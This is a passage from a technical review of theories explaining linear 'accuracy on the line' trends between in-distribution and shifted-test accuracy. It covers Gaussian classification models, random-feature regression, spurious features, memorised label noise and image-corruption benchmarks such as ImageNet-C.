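Miller and colleagues derive a line from the two clouds and the shift μ′ = αμ + βΔ, σ′ = γσ. Their Theorem 1 concerns a linear classifier θ without a threshold, and a direction Δ that is equally likely to point anywhere in d dimensions, independently of θ. For any δ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

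| OOD probit − (α/γ) · ID probit | ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d),

where log is the natural logarithm.

For one shifted classifier, the OOD probit is α/γ times the ID probit, plus (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖. Only the second term can move a classifier off the line, and its size depends on the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. Since Δ is equally likely to point in any direction, rotating the axes so that θ points along the first one doesn't change the distribution of Δ, and the cosine is then the first coordinate of Δ.

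The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. Values much larger than this are very rare. A standard result for random points on a sphere is

P(|Δ₁| > z) ≤ 2 exp(−dz²/2).

Setting the right side equal to δ gives z = √(2 log(2/δ)/d), and multiplying by β/(γσ) completes the proof. In two dimensions a random vector often points roughly along θ, but in 100,000 dimensions it is almost always nearly perpendicular to θ. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

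Miller and colleagues used d = 100,000, σ = 10^−1.5, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1 in their simulation, with a class mean of length 1. The factor β/(γσ) is 15.8 and the square root is 0.0086 for 95% probability, so the OOD probit lies within about 0.14 of 0.7 times the ID probit. A classifier with an ID accuracy of 97.7% should therefore get between 89.7% and 93.8% on the shifted data. The total variation bound would not be useful here, because the class means move by about 18 standard deviations and the original and shifted distributions barely overlap.

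Replacing δ by δ/N makes the bound hold for all N classifiers at once with probability at least 1 − δ, provided each is independent of Δ. This is true however similar the classifiers are to each other. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, the bound grows slowly with N, from 0.14 for one classifier to 0.23 for a thousand.

Dimension matters much more. If the same shift of 15.8 standard deviations happened in 100 dimensions, the bound for one classifier would be 4.3 probit units, which is too large to be useful.

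The simulated classifiers trained on only 30 to 100 examples and used between 50 and 3,000 of the coordinates, so their accuracies varied. With 50 coordinates, even the best possible rule classifies only about 76% of examples correctly. Logistic and ridge regression, two standard ways to fit a linear classifier, followed the predicted line. Nearest neighbours and random forests, two nonlinear methods that the theorem does not cover, also followed it. Miller and colleagues suggest that a similar analysis might apply to these two methods if their decision boundaries become nearly flat in this setting.

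When β = 0, the right side of the bound is zero and the line is exact in any dimension. Baek, Raghunthan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, restate this for clouds of any shape. If a shift only rescales the class mean or the whole covariance matrix, every linear classifier lies exactly on the line. Changes in direction or shape need further conditions and high dimension. (Their own subject is agreement between classifiers, which needs no labels.)

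Unlike the line from the difficulty model, this line has a zero intercept, so it passes through 50% on both axes. If a shift lowers the accuracy of classifiers that were better than chance, the slope must therefore be below 1. The line cannot run parallel to the diagonal and below it, as the line in the first difficulty example does. This restriction makes sense for two balanced classes, where guessing gets 50% on any data. With ten equally common classes, guessing gets 10% on both test sets, and a straight line through the 10% and 50% points would have a slope of 1. The predicted zero intercept therefore should not be taken literally for benchmarks with more than two classes, even if the rest of the argument carries over.

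The assumption that Δ is random is also questionable. Networks trained on the same slides may all rely on the same colour cue, so a new hospital's staining protocol that changes this cue would hurt all of them, even though nobody designed it to defeat a particular classifier. In the two-cloud model, the only useful direction for classifiers to share is μ. The rest of their weights is noise from the training sample, and a random Δ almost never aligns with that noise.

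### Shifts that oppose the weights

The bound no longer applies if Δ can depend on θ. If Δ = cθ/‖θ‖, with c between −1 and 1, then Δ has length |c| instead of 1, and θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ equals c. A negative c therefore lowers the OOD probit by β|c|/(γσ). The targeted shift described earlier, about half a standard deviation long, has c = −0.03. With the same settings, c = −1 would lower the probit by 15.8, and the classifier would misclassify almost every input.

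Other classifiers lose accuracy in proportion to the cosine between their weights and the target classifier's. This cosine can be tiny even when both classifiers are accurate. With these settings the best possible signal-to-noise ratio is 31.6, so a classifier with a ratio of 2 has a cosine of only 0.063 with μ. Two such classifiers trained on separate samples have the same ID accuracy but a cosine of about 0.004 with each other. A shift that lowers one's accuracy by half a probit unit therefore barely affects the other, and only the first drops below the line.

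Miller and colleagues link this case to the adversarial model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). That model uses the same two clouds but a different limit on the adversary, who may change every coordinate by up to ε. The most damaging attack on a linear classifier moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by ε‖θ‖₁/(σ‖θ‖), where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

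Consider an example with 10,000 coordinates, class means of +1 or −1 in each, and σ = 5. A classifier that uses a single training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights has a ratio of 3.9 and an accuracy above 99.99%. An adversary with ε = 0.25, one twentieth of a coordinate's standard deviation, lowers the ratio by about 4.0 and leaves the accuracy slightly below chance. The same adversary lowers the best classifier's ratio from 20 to 15. The single-example classifier is accurate only because it combines thousands of weakly informative coordinates, and its weights also contain a lot of noise that an adversary can exploit.

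Schmidt and colleagues prove that only more data would fix this. They let σ grow as d^(1/4), with a constant small enough that one training example suffices for 99% accuracy on unperturbed data. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d training examples, every learning algorithm, linear or not, has an expected error close to 50% against the adversary.

The proof draws the true class mean from a standard Gaussian. Conditional on the training data, the best estimate of that mean is a vector z̄, and new inputs of the two classes follow Gaussians centred at z̄ and −z̄. The adversary subtracts z̄ from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. Both Gaussians are then centred at zero, so any rule is wrong half the time on average. The adversary can do this only if no coordinate of z̄ exceeds ε. When the training examples are few and noisy, z̄ is small enough to cancel. With more data,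 z̄ approaches the true mean and becomes too large to cancel.

The adversary in this argument looks only at the training data, not at any classifier, and applies an ordinary mean shift that moves the two classes by the same fixed vector with opposite signs. Theorem 1 therefore fails if the shift depends on the training sample, even if the adversary cannot see the classifiers.

No adversary is necessary either. In Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, some features determine the label, others are nuisance features, and the shift affects only the nuisance features. Suppose a linear classifier puts weight on k of them, with sizes between τ and M. Suppose also that the mean shift opposes these weights by g on average, counting each feature in proportion to its weight, and that the shift's coordinates vary independently with spread s. If C is the largest positive score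 the classifier gives to any unshifted input and C is less than kτg, then each input it labelled positive changes label with probability at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τg − C/k)²/(2s²M²).

With 100 nuisance features, weights of 0.1, g = 0.5, s = 1 and C = 2, the shift lowers scores by 5 on average. Γ is 4.5, so at least 98.9% of these inputs change label.

This shift translates inputs from both classes in the same way and adds some spread. If the classes are balanced, an accurate classifier would fall to near 50% accuracy rather than 0%. Sanyal and colleagues also cover mixtures of shifts, which can reduce accuracy on both classes.

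Under the theorem, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises when something increases both ID accuracy and the weight on nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues argue that enlarging a dataset with some wrong labels does this if the classifier fits every label. The extra examples improve ID accuracy, but they also include more wrong labels, which the classifier can memorise only by using nuisance features. In tests with more than 400 networks on satellite images, ID and OOD accuracy were negatively related when the networks had fitted noisy labels perfectly, and positively related when the labels were clean or training stopped short of a perfect fit. The images also had a misleading association between region and label, but it did not produce a negative relationship when the labels were clean.

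*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on such misleading features, and the linear trend disappears when these conditions hold. The paper also audits leading benchmarks and finds that most still show the trend. A clean line may therefore reflect the choice of test shifts more than the properties of the classifiers.

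### Extra training data related to the shift

Theorem 1 also fails if the classifier has seen data that contain information about Δ, but in this case the effect is usually desirable. Miller and colleagues added a third distribution, similar to the shifted one, with twice the original variance and a class mean of μ′ + βΔ̃, where Δ̃ is another random direction. They trained logistic regression on examples from D plus 0, 50 or 100 examples from this third distribution. The extra data raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy, and the classifiers fell roughly on a separate line for each amount of extra data.

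The mechanism is easy to calculate for a simpler classifier, which averages the training examples after multiplying each by its label. With 300 of the coordinates and 100 examples from D, its accuracy averaged over the random directions is about 89.0% ID and 80.4% OOD. Adding 50 examples from the third source gives its weights a component along Δ, and OOD accuracy rises to 82.5%. ID accuracy falls to 88.0%, because the new examples are noisier and the directions Δ and Δ̃ are useless on the original data. The old line would predict 79.5% OOD accuracy for a classifier with 88.0% ID accuracy, so the extra data put this classifier three points above the line.

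This may explain why some classifiers pretrained on large outside datasets lie above the trend. It may also explain why others do not, since a large dataset helps in this way only if it contains information about the particular shift.

### Noise of a different shape

In the remaining departure from the line, the shift is independent of the classifier and the means don't move at all. The clouds start with a covariance Σ that is not the same in every direction, and the shift adds equal independent noise of variance v to every coordinate. The ratio of the new variance to the old, in the direction a classifier uses, is

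1 + v‖θ‖²/(θᵀΣθ).

All linear classifiers lie on one line through the origin only if this ratio is the same for every θ, which requires Σ to be a multiple of the identity. This requirement also holds in high dimensions, because it does not depend on any direction being random.

Miller and colleagues simulated data with 500 coordinates, 490 with variance 0.5 and 10 with variance 0.005, and added noise of variance 0.125 to each. The noise multiplies the variance of the 490 high-variance coordinates by 1.25, to 0.625, and that of the 10 low-variance coordinates by 26, to 0.13. A classifier with 97.7% accuracy that relies only on high-variance coordinates drops to 96.3%, while an equally accurate one that relies only on low-variance coordinates drops to 65.3%.

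Training on the original data pushes classifiers towards the quiet coordinates, since that is where the classes are easiest to tell apart. The best ID weights are Σ⁻¹μ, which multiply the class mean by 200 in a quiet coordinate and by 2 in a noisy one. If μ has length 1 and is spread evenly over the coordinates, the accuracies work out as follows:

| Weights | ID accuracy | Accuracy with added noise |
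|---|---|---|
| Σ⁻¹μ, best on the original data | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| μ, ignoring the variances | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Best on the noisy data | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The classifier that was seven points ahead is now eighteen points behind. Ten coordinates out of 500 cause nearly all of this.

In the simulation, the logistic and ridge classifiers that did well on the noisy data had a strong penalty on the squared length of θ, which discourages very large weights on a few coordinates. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights did not help. It encourages classifiers to use few coordinates, presumably the quiet ones.

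If the added noise has covariance proportional to Σ, the variance grows by the same factor in every direction and the linear trend is exact again. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on photographs and found a much tighter trend when the noise had the covariance of real images than when every pixel received equal noise.

### Classifiers that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the line by starting from the fact that image classifiers make more similar mistakes than their accuracies alone would imply. A weaker classifier is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong, and they call the probability that this happens on a given input the dominance probability. Their explanation does not use Gaussians, difficulty scores or linear classifiers.

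Consider the ideal case in which it is zero. Three classifiers have ID accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃, in increasing order, and each gets right everything the weaker ones do. The gain g₁ = a₂ − a₁ is then the share of inputs that defeat only the weakest classifier, and g₂ = a₃ − a₂ is the share that only the strongest gets right. On the new distribution these two groups of inputs become more or less common, by factors r₁ and r₂. If r₁ = r₂, the three points lie exactly on a line with that slope. Otherwise the middle classifier misses the line through the other two by

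|r₂ − r₁| · g₁g₂/(g₁ + g₂).

So the trend is nearly straight if the shift changes the frequency of both groups by similar factors, even if it changes the distribution enormously in other ways. For example, turning every pink slide purple would not affect the bound as long as the groups kept roughly the same relative sizes.

Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet classifiers, using the original test images and the new ones that Recht and colleagues collected. Dominance probabilities were below 9% for every pair of classifiers and below 5% for 76% of pairs. The relevant groups of inputs shrank by at most 31% or grew by at most 38%, plus a small allowance for rare groups. For perfectly ordered classifiers with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, those figures keep the middle one within 5.5 points of the line through the other two. Allowing dominance probabilities of up to 5% raises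 the limit to 8.4 points, and placing the line between the points instead of through two of them halves that to 4.2. This guarantee is rather loose, because even the worst classifier was within 4.4 points of a straight line over a much wider range of accuracies.

Neither condition is enough alone. Perfectly ordered classifiers with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could move to 50%, 90% and 90% under a large enough shift. If the three instead made their mistakes independently, a shift no larger than the one measured on ImageNet could move them to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, putting the second classifier below the first.

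The conditions are not necessary, though. Two accurate classifiers in the simulation of Theorem 1 can have almost perpendicular weights, as calculated above, and their errors are then almost independent. If their signal-to-noise ratios are 0.5 and 1, the weaker one is right and the stronger one wrong on 11% of inputs, more than for any pair of the ImageNet classifiers. They still lie close to the line, because a random shift treats them alike. There is also a practical example. Mania and Sra left out a 67th classifier because some of its groups of inputs changed in frequency far more than the others' did, yet it too lay near the trend. (Their argument can tolerate some violations of this kind.)

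Similarity is probably closer to what happens with real networks, since researchers can measure it and Theorem 1 doesn't predict it. But Mania and Sra say they do not know why classifiers are similar, or whether the cause lies in the training data, the designs or something else. Their account suggests looking for exceptions among classifiers whose mistakes are unlike those of earlier ones. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, was more robust on the new ImageNet test set than the trend predicted, and they guess that it is one of these. The Gaussian explanation would be that CLIP's training data contained information about the shift, and both explanations could be true.

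The two accounts also differ on the probit scale. In the Gaussian and difficulty models, the trend is straight on probit axes and curved on ordinary ones. On the ImageNet data, a straight line had an R² of 0.988 on ordinary axes and 0.998 on probit axes (1 is a perfect fit). Mania and Sra argue that the improvement may be accidental. Their assumptions allow the points to bend away from a straight line by a limited amount, and when they set the limits to cover 95% of the groups of inputs, the lowest curve allowed came close to the probit curve. The points may therefore follow the probit curve only because they bend as far as the assumptions allow. A line on ordinary axes with one kink, at the sixth-weakest classifier, fit almost as well as the straight line on probit axes, with an R² of 0.997.

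The kinked line fits slightly worse than the probit line despite having more adjustable parameters, which counts slightly against it. But so few classifiers fall below the kink that this dataset can hardly distinguish a smooth curve from two straight pieces. Miller and colleagues later found that probit axes straightened the trends on many other datasets, which makes the straight line here less likely to be a coincidence. However, logit axes, which plot the log-odds of the accuracy, worked about as well, so the straightness of these plots is weak evidence for anything specifically Gaussian.

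## What training does to robustness in Gaussian models

The accuracy formula requires only a classifier's weights, regardless of how they were obtained. In practice, the weights depend on the training set and the fitting method, so both affect how much a later shift reduces accuracy. The most detailed calculations of this effect are for regression, where the output is a number instead of a class and the error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the correct value.

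### Directions that vary little in the training data

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, calculated the effect of changing the inputs' covariance. The inputs follow a Gaussian with mean zero in training and testing. The true label is always the same weighted sum of the input's coordinates, so this is a covariate shift. The training labels contain noise with variance v.

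The principal directions of the training data are perpendicular axes along which the inputs vary independently. Let λᵢ be the variance of the training data along the i-th of these directions, and rᵢ the variance of the test data along the same direction. For ordinary linear regression with d coordinates and n training examples, where n is greater than d + 1,

test error = v · d/(n − d − 1) · (average of rᵢ/λᵢ).

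Label noise makes the fitted weights slightly wrong, and the errors are largest in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. For example, if nearly all the training photographs have the same brightness, the fitted weight on brightness is mostly noise. This does no harm until the classifier is given photographs that vary in brightness.

In an example with 100 coordinates, 301 examples and v = 1, the training variance is 4 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. Without a shift, the error is 0.50. If the two halves swap variances, the average ratio is 2.125 and the error rises to 1.06. If all of the variance moves into the high-variance half, with the total unchanged, the error falls to 0.31. Without label noise, the error would be zero in all three cases, because 301 examples determine 100 weights exactly.

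Tripuraneni and colleagues turned this into a general ordering of shifts. One shift is easier than another if its total variance is no larger and the ratio of its test variances to the other's never decreases as λ increases. In linear regression, an easier shift never gives a larger error. This is because 1/λ falls as λ rises while the ratio does not fall, and the average product of a falling quantity and a rising one is at most the product of their averages.

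Many pairs of shifts cannot be ranked this way. Suppose the training variances are 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04. Reversing their order and changing them to 0.04, 0.12, 0.6 and 0.24 are both harder than no shift, but neither ranks as harder than the other. In ordinary regression, the reversal multiplies the error by 4.4 and the other shift multiplies it by 2.9. Tripuraneni and colleagues used rearrangements like these to show that, for more flexible models, which of two unranked shifts is worse can depend on the model.

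### Why more features reduce the loss

Their main results concern random-feature regression, which resembles a neural network with one hidden layer. Each of the p features is a fixed nonlinear function of a random weighted sum of the inputs. Training adjusts only the weights that combine these features into a prediction, so the number of parameters, p, can vary without changing the data. The results are exact in the limit where n, d and p all grow in proportion.

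When p is greater than n and training has no penalty on large weights, their formula can be rearranged as

test error = E∞ + n/(p − n) · A · B.

Here E∞ is the error with unlimited features, A depends on the training data, and B increases with the test variances, especially in directions that varied little in training. More features help because the factor n/(p − n) shrinks as p grows. When p is barely above n, the model has almost no freedom in how it fits the noisy labels exactly, and it needs very large weights to do so. With more features, many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and the method selects the smallest. The factor is 1 when there are twice as many features as examples, and 0.1 when there are eleven times as many.

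Suppose that A · B is 0.2 and E∞ is 0.3 on ID data, and that they are 0.5 and 0.6 on OOD data. Going from p = 2n to p = 11n lowers the ID error from 0.50 to 0.32 and the OOD error from 1.10 to 0.65. The gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.33, but adding more features cannot bring it below 0.30.

The same formula makes the two errors linearly related, because both are linear functions of n/(p − n). The slope is the ratio of the two values of B. It is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one, provided the total variance stays the same. Tripuraneni and colleagues point to a similar pattern in ImageNet classifiers, where the slope was above 1 on greyscale images and below 1 on images that human annotators agreed about.

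This line relates squared errors, whereas the line in Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues relates probits of accuracy. The models on it differ only in p. Since their errors depend on a single number, the errors must lie on some curve, and only its straightness is surprising. The curve bends strongly when there are fewer features than examples. Because the hidden layer is random, the result does not cover the main advantage of large networks, which is that they learn their features.

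A penalty on large weights (a ridge penalty, proportional to the sum of their squares) changes the picture in a useful way. With unlimited features, equal total variance and the best penalty, the error is

average of rᵢ · c/(c + λᵢ),

where c is a constant set by the training data and the label noise. The fraction c/(c + λᵢ) is the share of the target that remains unlearned in direction i. With c = 1 and the variances of 4 and 1 used above, the error is 0.65 without a shift and 1.10 after the swap. The best penalty is the same for every shift, so a developer could tune it on ID data and lose nothing. With fewer features than examples this no longer holds, and hard shifts call for a much stronger penalty.

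These results assume that the label noise is small. If it is large, a harder shift can produce a smaller error, although Tripuraneni and colleagues found that tuning the penalty restored the expected order. The more important assumption is that the labelling rule never changes. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), which studies random-feature models for financial forecasting, found only two earlier articles on how such models perform out of distribution, both about covariate shift. It argues that changes in the labelling rule are at least as important. Most of the Gaussian class shifts considered so far change that rule.

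### When ID error determines OOD error

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) extended this kind of analysis to classification in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*. They use a single Gaussian centred at zero, split into two classes by a flat boundary: the true label is the sign of wᵀx for some fixed weights w, although training labels may be noisy. Only the covariance changes between training and test. Training can minimise any of a broad family of convex losses, with a ridge penalty.

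In high dimensions, every classifier trained this way has weights of the form

θ = a·w + c·(random noise),

restricted to the directions in which the training data vary. The number of examples, the loss, the penalty and the label noise affect only the two numbers a and c. Scaling all the weights does not change any prediction, so accuracy depends only on the ratio c/a. Two classifiers with the same ID error therefore have the same ratio, and the same OOD error.

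To get the relation itself, note that w and θ disagree on a share ω/π of a round cloud, where ω is the angle between them. The tangent of this angle is proportional to c/a. Let h be the average test variance over the directions covered in training, divided by the test variance along w. The shift multiplies the variance of the noise and of the true signal by different amounts, which gives

tan(π · OOD error) = √h · tan(π · ID error).

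With h = 4, an ID error of 10% becomes 18.3%, and an error of 2% becomes 4.0%. The shift roughly doubles the error of any accurate classifier. In the two-cloud model, by contrast, doubling the standard deviation multiplied an error of 2.3% by 7 and an error of 0.1% by 49. The results differ because the classes here do not overlap, so all errors come from inputs between the learned boundary and the true one. The number of these inputs is proportional to the angle between the two boundaries, whereas errors in the two-cloud model come from thin Gaussian tails.

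LeJeune and colleagues emphasise that their curve resembles the probit transformation. It matches the probit of twice the error to within one percentage point. One percentage point is large compared with an error of 0.1%, so the resemblance is weak evidence about very accurate classifiers.

If the test data also vary in directions absent from training, the OOD error has a minimum above zero. For example, if a fifth of the variance of wᵀx on the test data comes from such directions, a classifier with no ID errors would still misclassify 14.8% of the test inputs.

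The monotone relation holds for many training methods, but it depends on the measure of test performance and on the penalty used in training. When squared error measures test performance, the relation holds only if h = 1. It also fails when the measure is logistic or hinge loss, two common training losses. Choosing the classifier with the lowest ID loss can therefore be a mistake even when choosing the one with the highest ID accuracy would be right. If a penalty on the absolute values of the weights replaces the ridge penalty, the relation again holds only if h = 1.

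LeJeune and colleagues tested their curve on networks trained to tell odd digits from even ones. The networks learned from MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, and their accuracy on a harder set, ARDIS, was recorded at several stages of training. The curve fitted well for every architecture except ResNet50, but it had two adjustable numbers per architecture, so the test was not demanding. ARDIS accuracy also tended to dip when MNIST accuracy was around 90%, which is inconsistent with a monotone relation. LeJeune and colleagues attribute the dip to changes in the networks' features during training, which their theory does not model because it assumes fixed features.

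### Spurious features and dominant directions

In these models the target is random, so no direction is special. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, instead divide each input into a core part, which determines the label, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with the core. In photographs of boats, the boat is the core and the blue background is spurious. At test time the two parts are independent, so boats are no more likely than trucks to have blue backgrounds.

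With enough data, ordinary linear regression puts no weight on spurious coordinates on average, but adding a ridge penalty can make it do so. Suppose the target equals a core coordinate, which has a correlation of 0.8 with a spurious coordinate, and both have variance 1. With unlimited data and no penalty, the core and spurious weights are 1 and 0. A ridge penalty of 0.1 changes them to 0.81 and 0.14, because splitting weight between correlated coordinates reduces the sum of the squared weights. The mean squared error is 0.014 on ID data, where the spurious coordinate partly makes up for the reduced core weight, and 0.057 when the two coordinates are independent.

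A developer with limited, noisy data would still want some penalty, since it reduces ID error. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when there are enough examples and the core coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance, the penalty that minimises ID error lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious part. Reliance also tends to be greater when a few directions contain most of the spurious part's variance. In tests on photographs of boats and trucks, spreading the background's variance more evenly across directions reduced this reliance.

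They also show that random-feature models with far more features than examples behave like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when trained without one, because the nonlinear part of each feature acts as the penalty. In a simulation with 800 coordinates and 2,000 examples, the standard tanh activation was equivalent to a penalty of about 0.05, enough to produce clear reliance on the spurious part. A nearly linear activation gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance. These results are compatible with the finding that more features help, because that finding compares wide models with each other and averages over targets. A wide model can still be worse than plain linear regression for a particular target and shift.

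A single direction with much more variance than the rest, called a spike, can also raise or lower the error. Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, derive the exact error of the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly. With ten coordinates per example, no label noise and a target that lies entirely along the spike, their formula gives:

| Extra variance in the spike | Error |
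|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2.48 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |

A moderate spike increases the target's contribution before the model can learn it accurately, but a very large spike makes it easy to learn.

The benefit disappears if the spike's effect on the label changes after training. Li and Sonthalia call this covariate shift, but concept shift is the better name because the labelling rule changes. The direction that the model learned best then contributes the most error. If the true weight on the spike moves by 0.1 and the spike has a variance of 1,000, the change alone adds an error of roughly 0.1² × 1,000, or 10.

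### Memorised label noise

A classifier that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, can still be accurate on ID data. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) derives a condition for this in a Gaussian model: the contamination from nuisance features must be small relative to the signal that survives training. But the same contamination can reduce accuracy when the nuisance features shift.

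A rough calculation shows how fitting wrong labels puts weight on nuisance coordinates. Suppose one coordinate gives the true label, +1 or −1, and 10,000 nuisance coordinates each have variance 1. A classifier that uses only the informative coordinate gets every example with a flipped label wrong. To fit one such example exactly, training must change its score by 2, and the smallest change to the nuisance weights that does this has length about 2/√10,000, or 0.02. The nuisance vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so fitting N flipped labels produces a nuisance weight vector of length about 0.02√N.

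The nuisance weights have length 0.1 with 25 flipped labels and 0.4 with 400. On new ID data they only add noise to a score of +1 or −1, so accuracy is almost 100% with 25 flipped labels and 99.4% with 400. Shifting every input by 0.05 standard deviations per nuisance coordinate, directly against the weights, moves it a distance of 5. This lowers the scores of the classifier that memorised 25 labels by 0.5, and it still gets nearly everything right. The scores of the classifier that memorised 400 fall by 2, so it misclassifies almost every input of class +1.

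The theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, stated earlier, gives a lower bound on the probability of such an error. It applies when the shift opposes the nuisance weights strongly enough to lower the score, on average, by more than the largest positive score.

For Gaussian shifts the probability can be calculated exactly. Let every nuisance weight be 0.1, and let each coordinate move by 0.4 against its weight on average, with variance 1. For an input with a score of 0.5:

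| Nuisance weights k | Mean fall in score | Standard deviation | Probability of an error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 4.5% | does not apply |
| 25 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 84.1% | 39.3% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.0 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The mean falls in proportion to k, but the noise grows only as √k, so many small weights are enough to make an error almost certain.

This depends on the shift consistently opposing the weights. If each coordinate moved by 0.4 in a random direction instead, most of the effects would cancel, and the average probability of an error would be 32% at k = 100 and could not exceed 50% for any number of weights. The covariance shifts in the regression results have mean zero, so they cannot consistently oppose the weights either. This is the main reason large models that fit noisy labels are robust in one theory and fragile in the other.

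Sanyal and colleagues built this opposition into their linear simulation by choosing the mean shift after training and giving each component the opposite sign to its fitted weight. The data had one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, and 20% of the training labels were wrong. Larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, but with clean labels they raised both. As the shift came closer to perpendicular to the weights, the negative relation between ID and OOD accuracy weakened and eventually became positive. The simulation therefore confirms the mechanism but does not show how often natural shifts oppose the weights.

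In real data, the opposition can come from a misleading feature. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes how memorisation makes this worse. A model first learns an easy feature that predicts most training labels but is useless at test time. It then memorises the examples that contradict this feature, which leaves no training error to push the weights towards the true pattern.

Sanyal and colleagues varied the label noise in Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which colour is associated with the label. The task was to decide whether a digit was below 5. They set the strength of the colour association to 0.35 and 0.7 in two parts of the training data and to 0.1 in the OOD test data. Networks of widths from 16 to 2,048 all reached zero training error. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when there was little label noise, but they had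 lower OOD accuracy when there was more.

The larger test used satellite images of five kinds of object, and exactly fitted label noise reversed the trend there too. Each label was paired with a region of the world, and 90% of the training images followed this pairing. The label noise had a probability of 0.5. The OOD images came from a later period and did not have the added pairing. Some networks did not fit the noisy labels exactly, because of early stopping, a stronger penalty or a narrower design. Among these networks, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was positive but weaker than with clean labels.

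A further control removed the pairing between region and label but kept the noise, and the correlation fell close to zero. In these images, label noise alone removed the usual trend, but reversing it also required a misleading feature. A noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, and the digit experiments suggest that milder noise often leaves the trend positive. Stopping before an exact fit is still a sensible precaution for a developer with noisy labels, since the reversal appeared only in networks that had memorised the errors.

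## Experiments that add a known shift to images

When a classifier loses accuracy on new photographs, nobody knows exactly how the distribution has changed. If a theory predicts the wrong drop in accuracy, either the theory or the guess about the shift could be wrong. Researchers can remove this doubt by degrading every test image in the same way and keeping the original labels.

### Corruptions and their Gaussian counterparts

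*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test sets for these experiments. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Three types add noise, four blur the image, four imitate snow, frost, fog and brighter daylight, and four change the contrast, stretch small regions, pixelate or compress. CIFAR-10-C does the same to the CIFAR-10 test images, and both sets have four extra types. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the sets are meant to test networks on corruptions that were not in their training data.

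Their summary score, the mean corruption error (mCE), divides a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the result over the 15 types. ResNet-50, the 50-layer network that most later experiments start from, scores 76.7%. On clean images it makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so corruption removes much of its advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich took this as a sign that robustness itself had declined. On the probit scale, however, both networks lose about one unit, as ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to 39.2% accuracy and AlexNet from 56.5% to roughly 21%.

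Some corruptions resemble the Gaussian shifts. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports the accuracies below for an ordinary Inception v3 network, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Closest Gaussian shift | Where the resemblance is loose | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Shared translation | Bright areas saturate at white | 68.6% |
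| Fog | Translation, lower contrast and some added variance | Every image gets its own fog pattern | 60.0% |
| Contrast | Class means and spread shrink by the same factor | Faint detail disappears in rounding | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise | Variance inflation | Images vary far more in some directions than in others | 40.3% |

Other corruptions fit the Gaussian model less well. Shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of photons, is stronger in bright areas, so the variance it adds depends on the image. Blur shrinks fine detail but leaves smooth patterns alone, so modeling it would need a different α for each direction. Stretching small regions of the image has no obvious counterpart in the model.

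In the table, Inception v3 loses a lot of accuracy when contrast changes, even though a linear classifier with its boundary in the middle should lose none. As with denser staining, the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. But a deep network applies fixed thresholds at every layer that suit the scale of the training images, so it can fail on a change of scale that would not affect a single linear rule.

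Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the files contain compression artifacts as well as the named corruption. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 that they had trained on noisy images. On the most severe Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise in memory and 10% on the published files, although a person can hardly see the difference. Averaged over severities, training on noise raised accuracy by 27 percentage points when the noise was added in memory, but by less than 4 on the files. Results on the published "Gaussian noise" images therefore reflect noise followed by compression, which makes them a poor test of a formula about noise alone.

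### Noise with the covariance of the images

The most direct test of the Gaussian theory compares two kinds of noise. By the earlier covariance argument, noise with the same covariance as the images should preserve the linear trend, while noise of equal strength in every direction should break it if the images vary more in some directions than in others.

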